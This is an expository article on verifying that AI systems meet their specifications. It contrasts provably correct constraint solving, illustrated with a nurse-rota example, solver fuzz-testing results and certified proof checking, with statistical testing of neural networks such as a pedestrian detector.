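# Verifying that an AI system matches its specification: proof for symbolic systems, testing for learned ones

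## What does it mean for an AI system to match its specification?

A specification is a statement of what a system must do, precise enough that a given behaviour either meets it or does not. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. Software and hardware engineers have used both ideas for more than half a century, but the ideas carry over unevenly to artificial intelligence. For some AI systems, engineers can prove mathematically that no permitted input will lead to a wrong output. For most neural networks, engineers instead run the system many times, count the failures and estimate how often it will fail in use.

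Much of the difference lies in how the systems work inside. A symbolic system reasons from rules, facts or constraints that people have written out, and a patient reader could retrace the steps to its answer. A learned model, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from parameters, often millions or billions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the model's outputs fit the data. An engineer can read every parameter, but nobody wrote down the rule that they jointly implement. Many real systems combine both kinds, for instance a learned model that interprets a sensor and written rules that act on the result.

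Suppose a program draws up the shift rota for a hospital ward's twelve nurses for the next 28 days. Each day, each nurse works the early, late or night shift, or has the day off. The ward's written rules require at least three nurses on every early and late shift and at least two on every night shift. They also forbid working an early shift the day after a night shift or working more than five days in a row. The program is a constraint solver, a symbolic system that searches for values that satisfy a list of conditions.

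Now take a neural network that detects pedestrians in images from a car's camera. Its input is the brightness of each pixel, and its output is a list of boxes, ideally one around each person in view. The car's emergency brake acts on those boxes. Engineers trained the network on images in which people had drawn the boxes by hand.

### Specification, verification and validation

A specification states what the result must be and leaves open how to get it. The NATO (1969) report on a software engineering conference in Rome includes an example from Feldman, a participant, that defines the square root of Z as the X such that X × X = Z. This definition lets us check a proposed answer but gives no method for finding one. Even a specification this short is easy to get wrong. For Z = 9, it allows both 3 and −3, and for Z = 2, no computer that stores a fixed number of digits can meet it exactly. A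 working version would have to specify a sign and a tolerance.

Engineers often split a specification into two conditions. The precondition must hold before the system runs; for the square root, Z must not be negative. The postcondition must hold when the system has finished. A system meets the specification if every run that starts with the precondition true ends with the postcondition true. If the precondition is false, the specification requires nothing. For the rota program, the precondition might be that the input lists every nurse on the ward once, with her booked leave. The postcondition is that if a rota exists that respects the leave and breaks no rule, the program outputs one, and otherwise it reports that none exists.

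Many requirements fail to meet this standard. Boehm's survey *Software Engineering* (1979) repeats an example that W. A. Hosier published in 1961: "The program shall satisfactorily process all input traffic presented to it." Nobody can demonstrate that a program conforms to this requirement, because "satisfactorily" is undefined. Boehm found the same fault in projects his students described eighteen years later, where phrases like "appropriate response" were common. Formal specifications, at the other end of his scale, give every term a mathematical meaning. They take longer to write and more training to read, but they define exactly what a proof would have to show.

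The rota rules can be written as mathematics with little loss. The pedestrian detector has no full mathematical specification, since nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but its engineers can still check some exact requirements. Dijkstra, the Dutch computer scientist, argued in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970) that people confuse "exact" with "complete", and that a few broad requirements can be exact while the rest remain open. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) apply a similar idea to cars in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. They propose specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from any object while moving. This requirement does not mention the network.

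Meeting a specification is of little use if the specification describes the wrong thing. Validation means checking that the specification and the system built to it serve the need behind them. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits Boehm's 1984 paper with the usual way of distinguishing verification from validation. In verification, an engineer asks "am I building the product right?", and in validation, "am I building the right product?"

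In *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, Pezzè and Young (2008) distinguish verification, which compares two descriptions, such as a design and the code that implements it, from validation, which compares a description with people's actual needs. Verification can in principle end in a proof because both descriptions can be mathematical objects, but needs are not mathematical objects, so validation always involves human judgement. Following the testing theorist William Howden, Collofello (1988) concludes in *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation* that there is no absolute proof of correctness, only proof that one description of a product is equivalent to another.

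### Three gaps between the need and the behaviour

When an AI system does something that its users did not want, the departure can have entered at any of three places.

One gap lies between the need and the written specification. The ward's rules above do not require an experienced nurse on the night shift, so a solver that follows them perfectly may still leave two newly qualified nurses alone with the ward overnight. At the Rome conference, a participant named Oestreicher thought such gaps were more or less unavoidable. However precisely people specify a system, he said, they find once they have built it that it "isn't exactly what is wanted". Boehm describes an order-processing project whose programmers worked in an exemplary, structured way from a poorly chosen starting point. The finished system was more error-prone and more frustrating to use than the manual procedure it replaced. Needs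 can also change during development. Boehm reports that at one IBM software laboratory, a quarter of the requirements changed during the average project.

Verification addresses another gap, the one between the specification and the system. Suppose the rota program restarts its count of consecutive working days every Monday. It can then give a nurse ten days in a row, five up to Sunday and five after it, although the limit is five. The detector has a corresponding fault if the network returns no box for an image in which the hand-drawn label marks a person.

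The last gap is between the conditions the engineers assumed and those the system meets in use. The rota program may be correct for every accurate staff list and still produce a useless rota from a list that includes a nurse who resigned last week. A detector trained only on images taken in dry daylight may fail in snow at night. In both cases, the specification can be reasonable and the system can meet it under the stated conditions, but the result is still bad.

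People who investigate a real failure may disagree about which gap to blame. If the engineers wrote "the staff list is current" into the precondition, the case of the resigned nurse is a failure of conditions. But a ward manager could fairly reply that staff lists are never quite current, and that the specification was wrong because the engineers should have known this.

### System, property, environment

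In Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's formulation, the verifier, usually a program, takes three separate inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E; and a property, Φ. It answers yes or no to the question of whether S satisfies Φ in E. A "no" normally comes with a counterexample, a particular run in which the system violates the property. Some tools also support a "yes" with a certificate, a record of the reasoning that a separate program can check.

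For the rota program, S is the program, E is the set of all staff lists and leave requests that meet the precondition, and P is the postcondition. An engineer can write out all three. For the car, S includes the network and the brake, P might be the minimum distance, and E has to cover streets, weather, other drivers and pedestrians. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list all the relevant variables of rush-hour traffic. The traditional way to handle this is to let the environment do anything within loose limits, so that the model includes more behaviour than can really occur. This works badly for traffic because, if the other cars in the model may do almost anything, there is nearly always some manoeuvre that causes a crash, and the verifier produces a large number of counterexamples that would never occur on a real road.

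Of the three gaps, only the one between specification and system produces a "no" from the verifier. If P fails to capture the need, or E leaves out conditions that occur, the verifier can correctly return "yes" for a system that goes on to do harm. S also needs care because it is a model, and the system that runs on the ward's computer or in the car may differ from it.

### What a test covers and what a proof covers

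The most direct way to check whether a system matches its specification is to run it. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) calculated how long it would take to test every input to a very simple device, a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs of inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody could know in advance which ones they would ask for. Testing a sample might miss entire classes of critical cases.

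The larger a system is, the more reliable each component must be. Dijkstra estimated that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole system is correct with probability of about p^N. A system with a thousand components, each 99.9 percent likely to be correct, has roughly a 37 percent chance of being correct.

Dijkstra drew from the multiplier a remark that writers on software testing have repeated ever since. In its best-known form, it says that program testing can be used to show that bugs are present, "but never to show their absence". This sentence closes the section "On the reliability of mechanisms" in the *Notes* (dated August 1969, second edition April 1970). A shorter version appears in the NATO report on the Rome conference of October 1969: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." It directly follows a comment by Alan Perlis, who held that a number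 of properly studied test cases would exhaust the testing problem.

Dijkstra's remark is too strong if taken literally. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has only finitely many inputs, trying all of them does prove it correct. Pezzè and Young agree that exhaustive testing is a legitimate proof by cases. Even in Dijkstra's own example, a single modern processor doing one multiplication per nanosecond could test all 2^54 pairs in about 208 days. But the pedestrian detector can't be tested exhaustively. The number of possible colour images of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has more than two million digits. Testing such a system gives knowledge only about the inputs tried, and conclusions about other inputs need a further argument, usually a statistical one.

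A proof can cover untested inputs because it uses the program's structure. Dijkstra gives a fragment that takes two numbers, r and d, halves d, and then subtracts the new d from r if d ≤ r. The claim is that if 0 ≤ r < d holds before the fragment runs, it holds afterwards. Halving d leaves 0 ≤ r < 2d, in terms of the new d. If d ≤ r, then d ≤ r < 2d, and subtracting d from r gives 0 ≤ r < d. If d > r, the program subtracts nothing, and 0 ≤ r < d already holds. This argument covers infinitely many pairs of numbers without anyone having to run the program.

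They also assume that halving is exact. Many programming languages round down when they halve an odd whole number. If d starts at 3 and r at 2, both become 1, and r is no longer less than d. Dijkstra's reasoning is sound for exact arithmetic, but even a two-line program can run on a machine that doesn't meet that assumption, and there it fails.

Proof can find errors that testing misses. In Rome, Peter Lucas of IBM's Vienna laboratory said that an attempt to prove part of a compiler correct had exposed a mistake in how the compiler allocated storage. Neither the compiler's writers nor the product tests had found it. When asked how often such obscure errors occur in practice, Lucas answered that nobody knows.

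### Sound and complete

A method is sound if it never declares true what is false. Pezzè and Young give an example from the programming language Java. A Java compiler accepts a program only if every path through the code, including paths that could never run, gives each variable a value before using it. An accepted program will therefore never use a variable that lacks a value, but the compiler also rejects some harmless programs. Testing is not a sound way to declare programs correct, because a faulty program can pass every test in a finite set.

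A method is complete if it reaches a definite answer on every case, given enough time. (Pezzè and Young use the word differently, calling an analysis complete if it accepts every program that has the property, even if it also accepts some that lack it.) For example, a rota program might start from a random rota and swap shifts until no rule is broken. It is sound, because it stops only at a lawful rota. It is not complete, because if the ward has too few nurses for a lawful rota, it will go on swapping for ever. A program that tries every possible rota in turn is both sound and complete, since it either finds a lawful one or tries them all and correctly reports that there is none.

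For computer programs in general, no method can be both. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever end, and Pezzè and Young note that deciding almost every interesting property of program behaviour would require solving that problem. This limit does not apply to the ward's problem, because the number of candidate rotas is finite. But with four possibilities for each of twelve nurses on each of 28 days, there are 4^336 candidates, a number of 203 digits, so a useful solver has to rule out nearly all of them without checking them one by one.

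## How does constraint programming produce answers that are correct by construction?

A constraint solver searches the 4^336 candidate rotas by discarding them in large groups. It discards a group only when the ward's rules exclude every rota in it, and it outputs a rota only when every rule holds. If the solver works as designed, nobody needs to test whether its rotas satisfy the rules.

Constraint programming means writing problems for such solvers. In *Holy Grail Redux*, Freuder (2007) stated the goal he had set for the field ten years before: "The user states a problem; the computer solves it." Rossi, van Beek and Walsh (2006), in *Constraint Programming*, give the example of a university exam timetable. The user lists the exams, the room capacities and the pairs of exams that share students, and a general-purpose solver finds times and rooms. The same solver could draw up the ward's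 rota without any change to its code.

### The ward rota as a constraint problem

A constraint problem has variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints, which are conditions that the values must jointly meet. An assignment gives every variable one value from its domain. A solution is an assignment that satisfies all the constraints.

The rota needs one variable for each nurse on each day, 12 × 28 = 336 in all. Write s(n, d) for the shift of nurse n on day d. Its domain is {early, late, night, off}, or just {off} if the nurse has booked leave that day. The ward's rules then become these constraints:

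- For every day d, at least three of the variables s(1, d) to s(12, d) are early, at least three are late and at least two are night.
- For every nurse n and every day d from 1 to 27, if s(n, d) is night, then s(n, d + 1) is not early.
- For every nurse n and every day d from 1 to 23, at least one of the six variables s(n, d) to s(n, d + 5) is off.

Written out in full, that makes 84 + 324 + 276 = 684 constraints, but nobody has to type them all. *Mutational Fuzz Testing for Constraint Modeling Systems* (Vanroose, Bleukx and colleagues, 2024) explains that users normally write in a high-level modelling language such as MiniZinc, and a compiler translates their text into the simpler constraints that a particular solver accepts.

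The three lines above are both the specification and the program. The solver works directly from the rules, so there is no hand-written count of working days that could wrongly restart every Monday. If the ward lowers the limit on consecutive working days from five to four, the manager only has to change the six-day windows to five-day windows. A wrongly written rule still produces a wrong rota, and Freuder listed stating a real problem completely and correctly among the tasks that still needed work.

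### Propagation, branching and backtracking

The solver keeps a list of the values still possible for each variable, called its domain. It shortens these lists by propagation, which means removing values that cannot appear in any solution. If nurse 4 works the night of day 10, the solver can remove "early" from her domain for day 11. If four of the twelve nurses have leave on day 3, only eight remain to fill that day's 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 places, so the solver removes "off" from the domains of all eight. If five have leave, only seven remain, and the solver can report, without looking at any other day, that no rota exists.

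A propagator is the code that removes impossible values for one constraint. When one propagator removes a value, another may be able to remove more, so the solver keeps running them until none of them changes anything. In *Efficient Constraint Propagation Engines*, Schulte and Stuckey give an example with two constraints, x₁ = 2x₂ and x₁ = 3x₃, where x₁ starts with the range 0 to 17, x₂ with 0 to 9 and x₃ with 0 to 6. The propagators adjust only the ends of each range. They lower the upper end for x₁ from 17 to 16, then to 15, 14 and 12, and then stop. The range 0 to 12 still holds thirteen values, but only 0, 6 and 12 occur in solutions, because x₁ has to be a multiple of 6. Propagation often leaves impossible values like these, because finding them all would take too long.

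When propagation stops and some variable still has several possible values, the solver branches. It usually picks one variable, tries one of its values in one branch and keeps the remaining values for another. It then propagates again inside the branch. If a domain becomes empty, the branch contains no solution, and the solver backtracks to an earlier split and takes a branch it has not yet tried. If every variable has exactly one value left and no propagator detects a violated constraint, the solver outputs the assignment.

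A problem small enough to work by hand comes from Flippo, Sidorov and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Verified Certification of Constraint Programming Proofs*. The variable x has the domain {0, 1, 2}, while y and z both have {0, 1}. The constraints are

5x + 4y ≤ 6 and x + y + z ≥ 3.

Since 4y is at least 0, 5x is at most 6, and the solver removes 2 from the domain of x. Each of the three variables is now at most 1, so their sum can reach 3 only if all of them equal 1, and the solver removes 0 from their domains. But with x = 1, the inequality 5x + 4y ≤ 6 requires 4y ≤ 1, which rules out y = 1. The domain of y is now empty, so the problem has no solution. The solver has excluded all twelve possible assignments without trying any of them.

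If we replace 3 with 2, the solver again removes 2 from the domain of x, but then propagation stops because the sum constraint allows any one variable to be 0 as long as the other two are 1. The solver then branches on x. With x = 0, the sum forces y = 1 and z = 1, which gives (0, 1, 1). This satisfies both constraints, since 4 ≤ 6 and 2 ≥ 2. A user who needs only one solution can stop there. To find all solutions, the solver backtracks to x = 1, where 4y ≤ 1 forces y = 0 and the sum then forces z = 1. This gives (1, 0, 1), the only other solution.

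### Why the answers are correct

The solver's correctness rests on three invariants, conditions that hold throughout every run. Schulte and Stuckey state each of them formally.

- Propagation removes no solution. For a constraint c, let D be the current domains and f(D) the domains after propagator f has run. The assignments in D that satisfy c must be exactly the assignments in f(D) that satisfy c.
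- Branches cover all cases. Every solution within the current domains must lie in at least one branch.
- The solver accepts an assignment only if every constraint holds. Once each variable has a single value, the propagators for a constraint must leave the domains unchanged if the assignment satisfies it, and must remove a value if it does not.

Even a propagator that never removes anything meets the condition on propagation, as Schulte and Stuckey point out. A propagator that removes less can make the search longer, but it can't make an answer wrong, so solver developers have a lot of freedom to trade thoroughness for speed.

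If the solver outputs an assignment, the acceptance condition guarantees that it is a solution, however the solver found it. If the solver reports that no solution exists, then propagation emptied a domain at every dead end. Propagation never removes a solution, so none of those branches contained one. The branches of a split cover every case, so if none of them contains a solution, there was none before the split either. Repeating this step back to the first split shows that the original problem has no solution. The method is therefore sound, since both kinds of answer are correct.

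Completeness also requires the solver to stop. The rota's domains start with at most 336 × 4 = 1,344 values in total, and every split leaves each branch with fewer. Along any path through the search, the solver can remove at most 1,008 values before each variable has just one left, and removing another would empty a domain. Every path therefore ends, and there are finitely many paths, so the solver always reaches an answer.

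This argument fails for infinite domains. For example, no positive whole numbers x and y satisfy x² = 2y², because the square root of 2 is not a fraction, but a solver that tries one pair after another will never finish. *Constraint Logic Programming over Infinite Domains with an Application to Proof* (Krings and Leuschel, 2017) describes a solver for such cases. When the solver finds no solution, it returns "definitely false" if it has exhausted the possibilities and "unknown" if it has given up, so the method remains sound but is no longer complete.

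### The all-different constraint

The amount of search a problem needs depends heavily on how much of the problem each propagator processes at once. The standard example is the all-different constraint, which requires a group of variables to all take different values.

Suppose the ward manager wants three newly qualified nurses, Ana, Ben and Cleo, on three different shifts on the same day. Ana and Ben can each work only early or late, and Cleo can work only late or night. Ana and Ben will take the early and late shifts between them, so Cleo must work the night shift. Van Hoeve's *The alldifferent Constraint* uses the same pattern with numbers: if x₁ and x₂ both have the domain {1, 2} and x₃ has {2, 3}, then x₃ must be 3.

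A solver that breaks the constraint into pairs doesn't immediately rule out the late shift for Cleo. It requires separately that Ana's shift differ from Ben's, Ana's from Cleo's, and Ben's from Cleo's. Each condition alone allows Cleo to work late, because Ana could then work early, and so could Ben. Only the three together rule it out. The solver still gets the right answer, but it has to branch. It tries Cleo on the late shift, finds that Ana and Ben must both work early, and backtracks.

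By a theorem of Philip Hall, an all-different constraint has a solution if and only if no group of its variables has fewer values between them than there are variables in the group. The condition is obviously necessary, since three nurses can't work two different shifts without two of them sharing one. The more useful direction is that a solution always exists if no group is short of values. To test whether Cleo can work late, the solver tentatively assigns her that shift. The three nurses then have only two values between them, early and late, so Hall's condition fails and the solver removes "late" from Cleo's domain. If Cleo, like the others, could work only early or late, the condition would fail at once and the solver would report that the manager's wish is impossible.

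To enforce an all-different constraint, solvers look for a complete matching, which pairs each variable with a value of its own. They keep a value for a variable only if at least one complete matching pairs the two. This is faster than checking every group of variables separately, since even twelve variables form 4,095 groups. According to Rossi and colleagues, removing every unsupported value takes worst-case time of the order of r × d^r for an arbitrary constraint on r variables with d values each, and r² × d for all-different. With twelve variables and twelve values, these come to about 10^14 and 1,728.

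The handbook chapter describes other constraints of this kind, including one that sets a minimum and maximum for how many variables take each value. This constraint is common in staff rostering, and one per day could express all of the ward's staffing levels.

### A rota is easier to check than its absence

A nurse who doubts a finished rota can check it by hand against the 684 constraints, without knowing how the solver found it. But if the solver reports that no valid rota exists, she must either trust the solver or follow an argument that rules out all 4^336 candidates.

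Flippo and colleagues make the same contrast and extend it to claims that a solution is optimal. When a solver reports that a solution with objective value v minimizes the objective, it is also reporting that the original problem has no solution under the extra constraint "the objective value is at most v − 1".

Such claims sometimes have short proofs. Suppose the manager wants the busiest nurse to work as few shifts as possible. The ward has to fill at least 8 × 28 = 224 shifts, and twelve nurses working 18 each would fill only 216. Somebody must work at least 19, so a rota in which nobody works more than 19 is the best possible. Usually, though, nobody knows a proof this short.

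*A Certified Constraint Solver over Finite Domains* (Carlier, Dubois and Gotlieb, 2012) illustrates the difference between checking a solution and proving that no better one exists. A Golomb ruler has marks at whole-number positions, placed so that no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. The paper's solver found one with six marks, at 0, 2, 7, 13, 16 and 17. Checking this ruler takes fifteen subtractions, but the solver needed about 23 seconds to establish that no six-mark ruler is shorter than 17.

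A quick check detects any wrong rota that a faulty solver outputs, but no equally quick check detects a false answer of "none", meaning that no valid rota exists. Some solvers therefore now write a certificate of their reasoning.

### Search can take exponential time

Rossi and colleagues note that constraint problems are NP-complete in general. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method solves every such problem in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. In bad cases, each additional variable multiplies the amount of searching required.

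One such case is the pigeonhole problem, in which pigeons must be put into too few holes with no two sharing. A person sees immediately that this is impossible. Carlier and colleagues gave the problem to their solver, which breaks the all-different constraint into pairwise constraints. The solver took 17 milliseconds at size 7, 158 milliseconds at size 8, 1.6 seconds at size 9 and 17.5 seconds at size 10. If the time kept growing elevenfold with each step, size 20 would take more than 14,000 years. A propagator based on Hall's theorem would compare the number of pigeons with the number of holes and finish at once. Some problems have no structure that a known propagator can exploit, though, and the hard cases still take exponential time.

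There are many ways to shorten typical searches. A common one is to branch on the variable with the fewest values left. Another is to record the combination of values that caused a dead end, so that the solver can avoid it elsewhere. Neither affects correctness, because the branches still cover all cases in any order, and the recorded combination could not have been part of a solution. The effect on speed can be large and hard to predict. Rossi and colleagues report that even changing how the solver breaks ties between variables can greatly alter the running time.

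In practice, most users set a time limit. Flippo and colleagues gave their solver Pumpkin 20 minutes for each of 161 problems from a 2025 solver competition. For 27 of them, it proved either that a solution was optimal or that no solution existed. Their set-up handled only a few kinds of constraint directly and broke up the rest, which probably made the task harder. The solved problems ranged from 125 variables to more than a million, so size alone does not reliably predict difficulty.

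A solver that runs out of time is still sound if it reports "unknown". By then it may have found a good rota without proving that it is the best. Completeness guarantees only that the solver will eventually give an answer, and a ward manager who needs next month's rota by Friday can't always wait that long.

### Deriving a program from its specification

"Correct by construction" has an older sense, in which a programmer derives a program from its specification in small steps. Runge, Bordis and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Flexible Correct-by-Construction Programming*. The programmer starts with a precondition P, a postcondition Q and a hole where the program should be. She may fill a hole using one of eight rules, for example with an assignment, a choice between cases or a loop. She may also split a hole in two by choosing a condition that the first part must establish and the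 second may rely on. Before using a rule, she must prove its side condition. When no holes remain, the program meets the specification.

Their example is a program that finds the largest number in a list. The precondition is that the list has at least one element. The postcondition is that the result is in the list and no element is larger. The programmer introduces a variable i for the largest number so far, which starts as the first element, and a counter j for the number of elements examined, which starts at 1. She then fills the main hole with a loop and chooses the invariant "i is the largest of the first j elements". Inside the loop, the program compares i with the next element, replaces i if that element is larger, and adds 1 to j, which keeps the invariant true. The number of unexamined elements falls with every pass, so the loop ends, and when it does, j equals the length of the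 list. Because the invariant still holds, i is the largest element in the whole list, which satisfies the postcondition.

Computer scientists call each such step a refinement. *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories* (2026) explains that the theory places specifications and programs in a single ordering. Each step replaces a description with a more definite one that still meets all the earlier requirements. If B refines A and C refines B, then C refines A, so a program reached through a chain of refinements still meets the original specification. In *X-by-Construction Meets AI* (2025), ter Beek, Cleophas and colleagues write that tests of a program built this way serve only to validate the construction process, not to find bugs.

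The method is demanding to use. Runge and colleagues favour it but concede that its rules are rigid, allow only one language construct at a time and need special tools. They propose a looser version in which the programmer fills a hole with a whole block of code and proves the block correct in a single step.

Constraint solving resembles refinement in that the solver starts with every candidate and narrows the domains by steps that lose no solution. But these steps construct an answer, whereas refinement constructs a program. The program for the largest element works on any non-empty list and needs only one pass. A constraint solver could also find the largest element from the two conditions in the postcondition, but it would have to search again for each new list. In return, its users don't have to prove anything. The solver's developers have to argue that each propagator never removes a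 solution, then write code that matches the argument.

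## Can the solver itself be trusted?

The correctness argument for constraint solving covers the algorithm, but the code that implements it can still contain bugs. If a programmer writes < instead of ≤ in one propagator, the solver may remove a value that belongs to a solution and then report that no rota exists when one does. Such bugs occur even in mature, widely used solvers.

### Bugs in working solvers

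Testing a solver is difficult because the tester needs to know the right answer, and often only a solver can find it. Vanroose and colleagues avoid this problem by changing test problems in ways that should not affect their solutions. They tested CPMpy, a Python library that translates a user's constraints into the forms that various solvers accept. They collected 1,240 problems from CPMpy's own tests, most of them small and each with at least one solution. Their program picks a problem, adds constraints that already follow from the existing ones, and checks that the solutions are still the same. For example, if a problem contains y + min(p, q) > 3, the program may add 5 × (y + min(p, q)) > 15. This is a form of fuzz testing, which runs software on many randomly generated inputs.

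The added constraints are redundant, but they exercise parts of the translator and the solver that simpler problems may never reach. The team compared five ways of checking the result. The most productive was to fix every variable at its value in a known solution and check that the solver still accepts that solution. This takes almost no search, and it exposed more bugs than counting the solutions or listing them all.

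Over about a year and a half, the team found 52 distinct bugs. Most were crashes, which a user notices at once, but 13 were soundness bugs, which produce a wrong answer without warning. Five of those 13 came from the underlying solvers (two from OR-Tools and three from MiniZinc). In one case, the solver Gecode, running through MiniZinc, marked problems as unsolvable even though another solver solved them. Guns (2025) reports in *CPMpy, new release* that the tests of CPMpy's translation steps now include active fuzz testing.

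In *Validating Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers*, Zhou, Xu and Sun (2026) instead built problems around a known solution. In a mixed-integer program, the constraints are linear inequalities, some variables must be whole numbers, and the solver looks for the solution that minimizes a linear objective such as cost. Their program, Flip, first chooses a solution, for example x₀ = −12 and x₁ = 64. It then generates random inequalities and reverses any that the chosen solution violates, so the problem must have a solution. The commercial solver Gurobi reported that one such problem, with two variables and six inequalities, had no solution.

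Flip makes an unsolvable problem by having a reference solver find the minimum of the objective, then adding a constraint that requires a lower value. In one case the minimum was 1343.12, and the new constraint required at most 1343. The open-source solver SCIP still returned a "solution" because it had discarded another constraint that it wrongly treated as redundant.

The unsolvable problems depend on the reference solver being right. For solvable problems, Flip has a solution that may not be optimal, so it compares the optimal values that different solvers return. If these values differ by more than rounding error, at least one solver is wrong.

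| Solver | Confirmed bugs | Of these, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| SCIP | 23 | 9 |
| CBC | 19 | 10 |
| HiGHS | 18 | 9 |
| Mosek (commercial) | 5 | 5 |
| Gurobi (commercial) | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 67 | 35 |

Zhou and colleagues filed 80 bug reports, of which the developers had confirmed 67 and fixed 54 by the time of the paper. The commercial solvers did better, perhaps because their makers test more before release. But the team ran the open-source solvers with internal checks switched on, which turn some hidden inconsistencies into crashes. Commercial releases normally have those checks off, so the column of wrong answers is the fairer comparison.

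Neither set of counts measures how often a solver fails. Fuzz testing deliberately produces strange problems, and a solver with ten known bugs may still answer nearly every ordinary problem correctly.

Organisers of solver competitions also have trouble detecting wrong answers. CRIL's *PB'25 competition* (2025), the results page of a contest for solvers whose variables are all 0 or 1, warns that only the solutions that solvers return are certain, because a program checks each one. When a solver answers "unsatisfiable" or "optimum found", the organisers can check only whether another solver found a solution, or a better one. If none did, a false claim goes unnoticed.

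### Proving the solver correct

The most direct remedy is to prove that the code does what the algorithm requires. Carlier and colleagues did this with Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant. People use it to write programs, statements about them and proofs in one formal language, and the software checks every step of each proof. The team wrote a constraint solver in Coq, proved it sound and complete, and used Coq to translate it automatically into OCaml, an ordinary programming language.

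The team's solver handles constraints between two variables. Its basic operation takes a constraint on x and y and removes every value of x that is incompatible with all remaining values of y. This may leave values of other variables with no compatible value, so the solver puts the affected constraints back in a queue, and it stops propagating when the queue is empty. One of the main theorems is that, at that point, every remaining value has a compatible value under every constraint on its variable. The proof relies on the invariant that any constraint that could still remove a value is in the queue. The team found it hardest to discover this invariant and other assumptions that descriptions of the algorithm usually leave unstated.

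The finished development has about 8,500 lines and 200 lemmas. It covers every answer the solver can give, including "none". But users must supply the code that decides whether two values satisfy a constraint, and the proof assumes this code is right. The proof also does not cover the program the team wrote to break additions of three variables into pairs.

Verified solvers tend to be slower than unverified ones, and Carlier and colleagues did not expect theirs to compete with solvers such as Gecode. Fast solvers rely on a lot of specialised code. A verified solver needs a proof for each technique it adopts, and that proof may need repair whenever a developer changes the code. Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts (2025), in *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)*, note that formal verification often reduces the performance that made these solvers successful. Carlier and colleagues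 suggested using their solver to double-check a faster one's report that no solution exists, but the slower solver then has to solve the hard problem again.

### Checking each answer

Checking each of a solver's answers usually takes less work than verifying the solver itself. The solver writes a certificate for each answer, and a program called a proof checker accepts it only if every step is valid. The solver can then be as complex as its developers like. If a bug leads it to a false conclusion, no valid certificate for that conclusion exists, so a sound checker will reject any certificate the solver writes for it.

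This guarantee is narrower than a verified solver's because it covers only the answer being checked. If the checker rejects a certificate, the user knows that something went wrong but still has no answer she can rely on.

Flippo and colleagues work through a complete twelve-line certificate for the unsolvable problem from the previous section, where 5x + 4y ≤ 6, x + y + z ≥ 3, x is 0, 1 or 2, and y and z are each 0 or 1.

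| Line | Statement | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If y ≥ 0, then x ≤ 1 | 5x + 4y ≤ 6 |
| 2 | If x ≥ 1, then y ≤ 0 | 5x + 4y ≤ 6 |
| 3 | If x ≤ 1 and z ≤ 1, then y ≥ 1 | x + y + z ≥ 3 |
| 4 | x ≥ 1, y ≥ 0 and z ≤ 1 cannot all hold | lines 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | If y ≥ 0 and z ≤ 1, then x ≤ 0 | line 4 |
| 6 | If y ≤ 1 and z ≤ 1, then x ≥ 1 | x + y + z ≥ 3 |
| 7 | y ≥ 0, y ≤ 1 and z ≤ 1 cannot all hold | lines 5 and 6 |
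| 8 | y ≥ 0 | domain of y |
| 9 | y ≤ 1 | domain of y |
| 10 | z ≤ 1 | domain of z |
| 11 | y ≥ 0, y ≤ 1 and z ≤ 1 cannot all hold | line 7 |
| 12 | Contradiction: there is no solution | lines 8 to 11 |

Lines 1, 2, 3 and 6 each follow from a single constraint, and the checker confirms each one by showing that its opposite would violate that constraint. For line 1, it assumes the opposite of the conclusion, which is x ≥ 2, together with y ≥ 0. Then 5x + 4y is at least 10, but the constraint allows at most 6. For line 3, it assumes y ≤ 0, together with x ≤ 1 and z ≤ 1. Then x + y + z is at most 2, but the constraint requires at least 3.

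To check line 4, the checker starts from x ≥ 1, y ≥ 0 and z ≤ 1 and applies the three lines above it in order. Line 1 gives x ≤ 1, line 2 gives y ≤ 0, and line 3 gives y ≥ 1. Since y cannot be both at most 0 and at least 1, the three starting conditions cannot all hold. Line 5 restates this as the implication that if y ≥ 0 and z ≤ 1, then x < 1. Line 6 requires x ≥ 1, and line 7 records the conflict.

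Everything up to line 7 is conditional, so it holds whatever the domains are. Lines 8 to 10 add the domains of y and z, which meet all the conditions in line 7, and the contradiction follows. (Line 11 repeats line 7 because each stage's conclusion may use only lines from that stage, a rule that keeps the checker simple.) The certificate never uses the domain of x, so it also proves that there would be no solution if x could be any whole number.

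Suppose a faulty propagator had removed 1 as well as 2 from the domain of x. The certificate would then contain the line "if y ≥ 0, then x ≤ 0". The checker would combine y ≥ 0 with x ≥ 1 and calculate that 5x + 4y can be as low as 5. The constraint allows 5, so the checker would reject the line.

Other constraints need other rules. For all-different, the checker uses Hall's condition. To rule out the late shift for Cleo in the earlier example, the solver may have had to search for a group of nurses with too few shifts between them, but the checker only has to count the shifts open to that group.

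### What the user still has to trust

The trusted base of a verified system is everything the proof relies on but does not cover. Flippo and colleagues designed their checker, FznDrcpCheck, to keep this base small. It reads certificates in the DRCP (Deletion Reverse Constraint Propagation) format. They wrote it in Rocq and proved that whenever it accepts a certificate, the conclusion follows from the problem.

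The checker has about 8,700 lines, but a user needs to read and trust only about 200 of them. These define what a constraint problem is, what each constraint means and what it means for a checker to be sound. The rest is the checker's code and its proofs, which Rocq has checked. The user doesn't have to trust any of the about 63,000 lines in the Pumpkin solver and the program that completes its certificates. Nor does the user have to trust the code that reads the certificate from a file, because the soundness theorem covers any certificate, including one that this code has misread.

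The user still relies on Rocq, the OCaml compiler and the computer that runs the checker. An error in one of these could make the checker accept an invalid certificate. Flippo and colleagues consider the chance of this negligible, which is reasonable, but they have not proved it.

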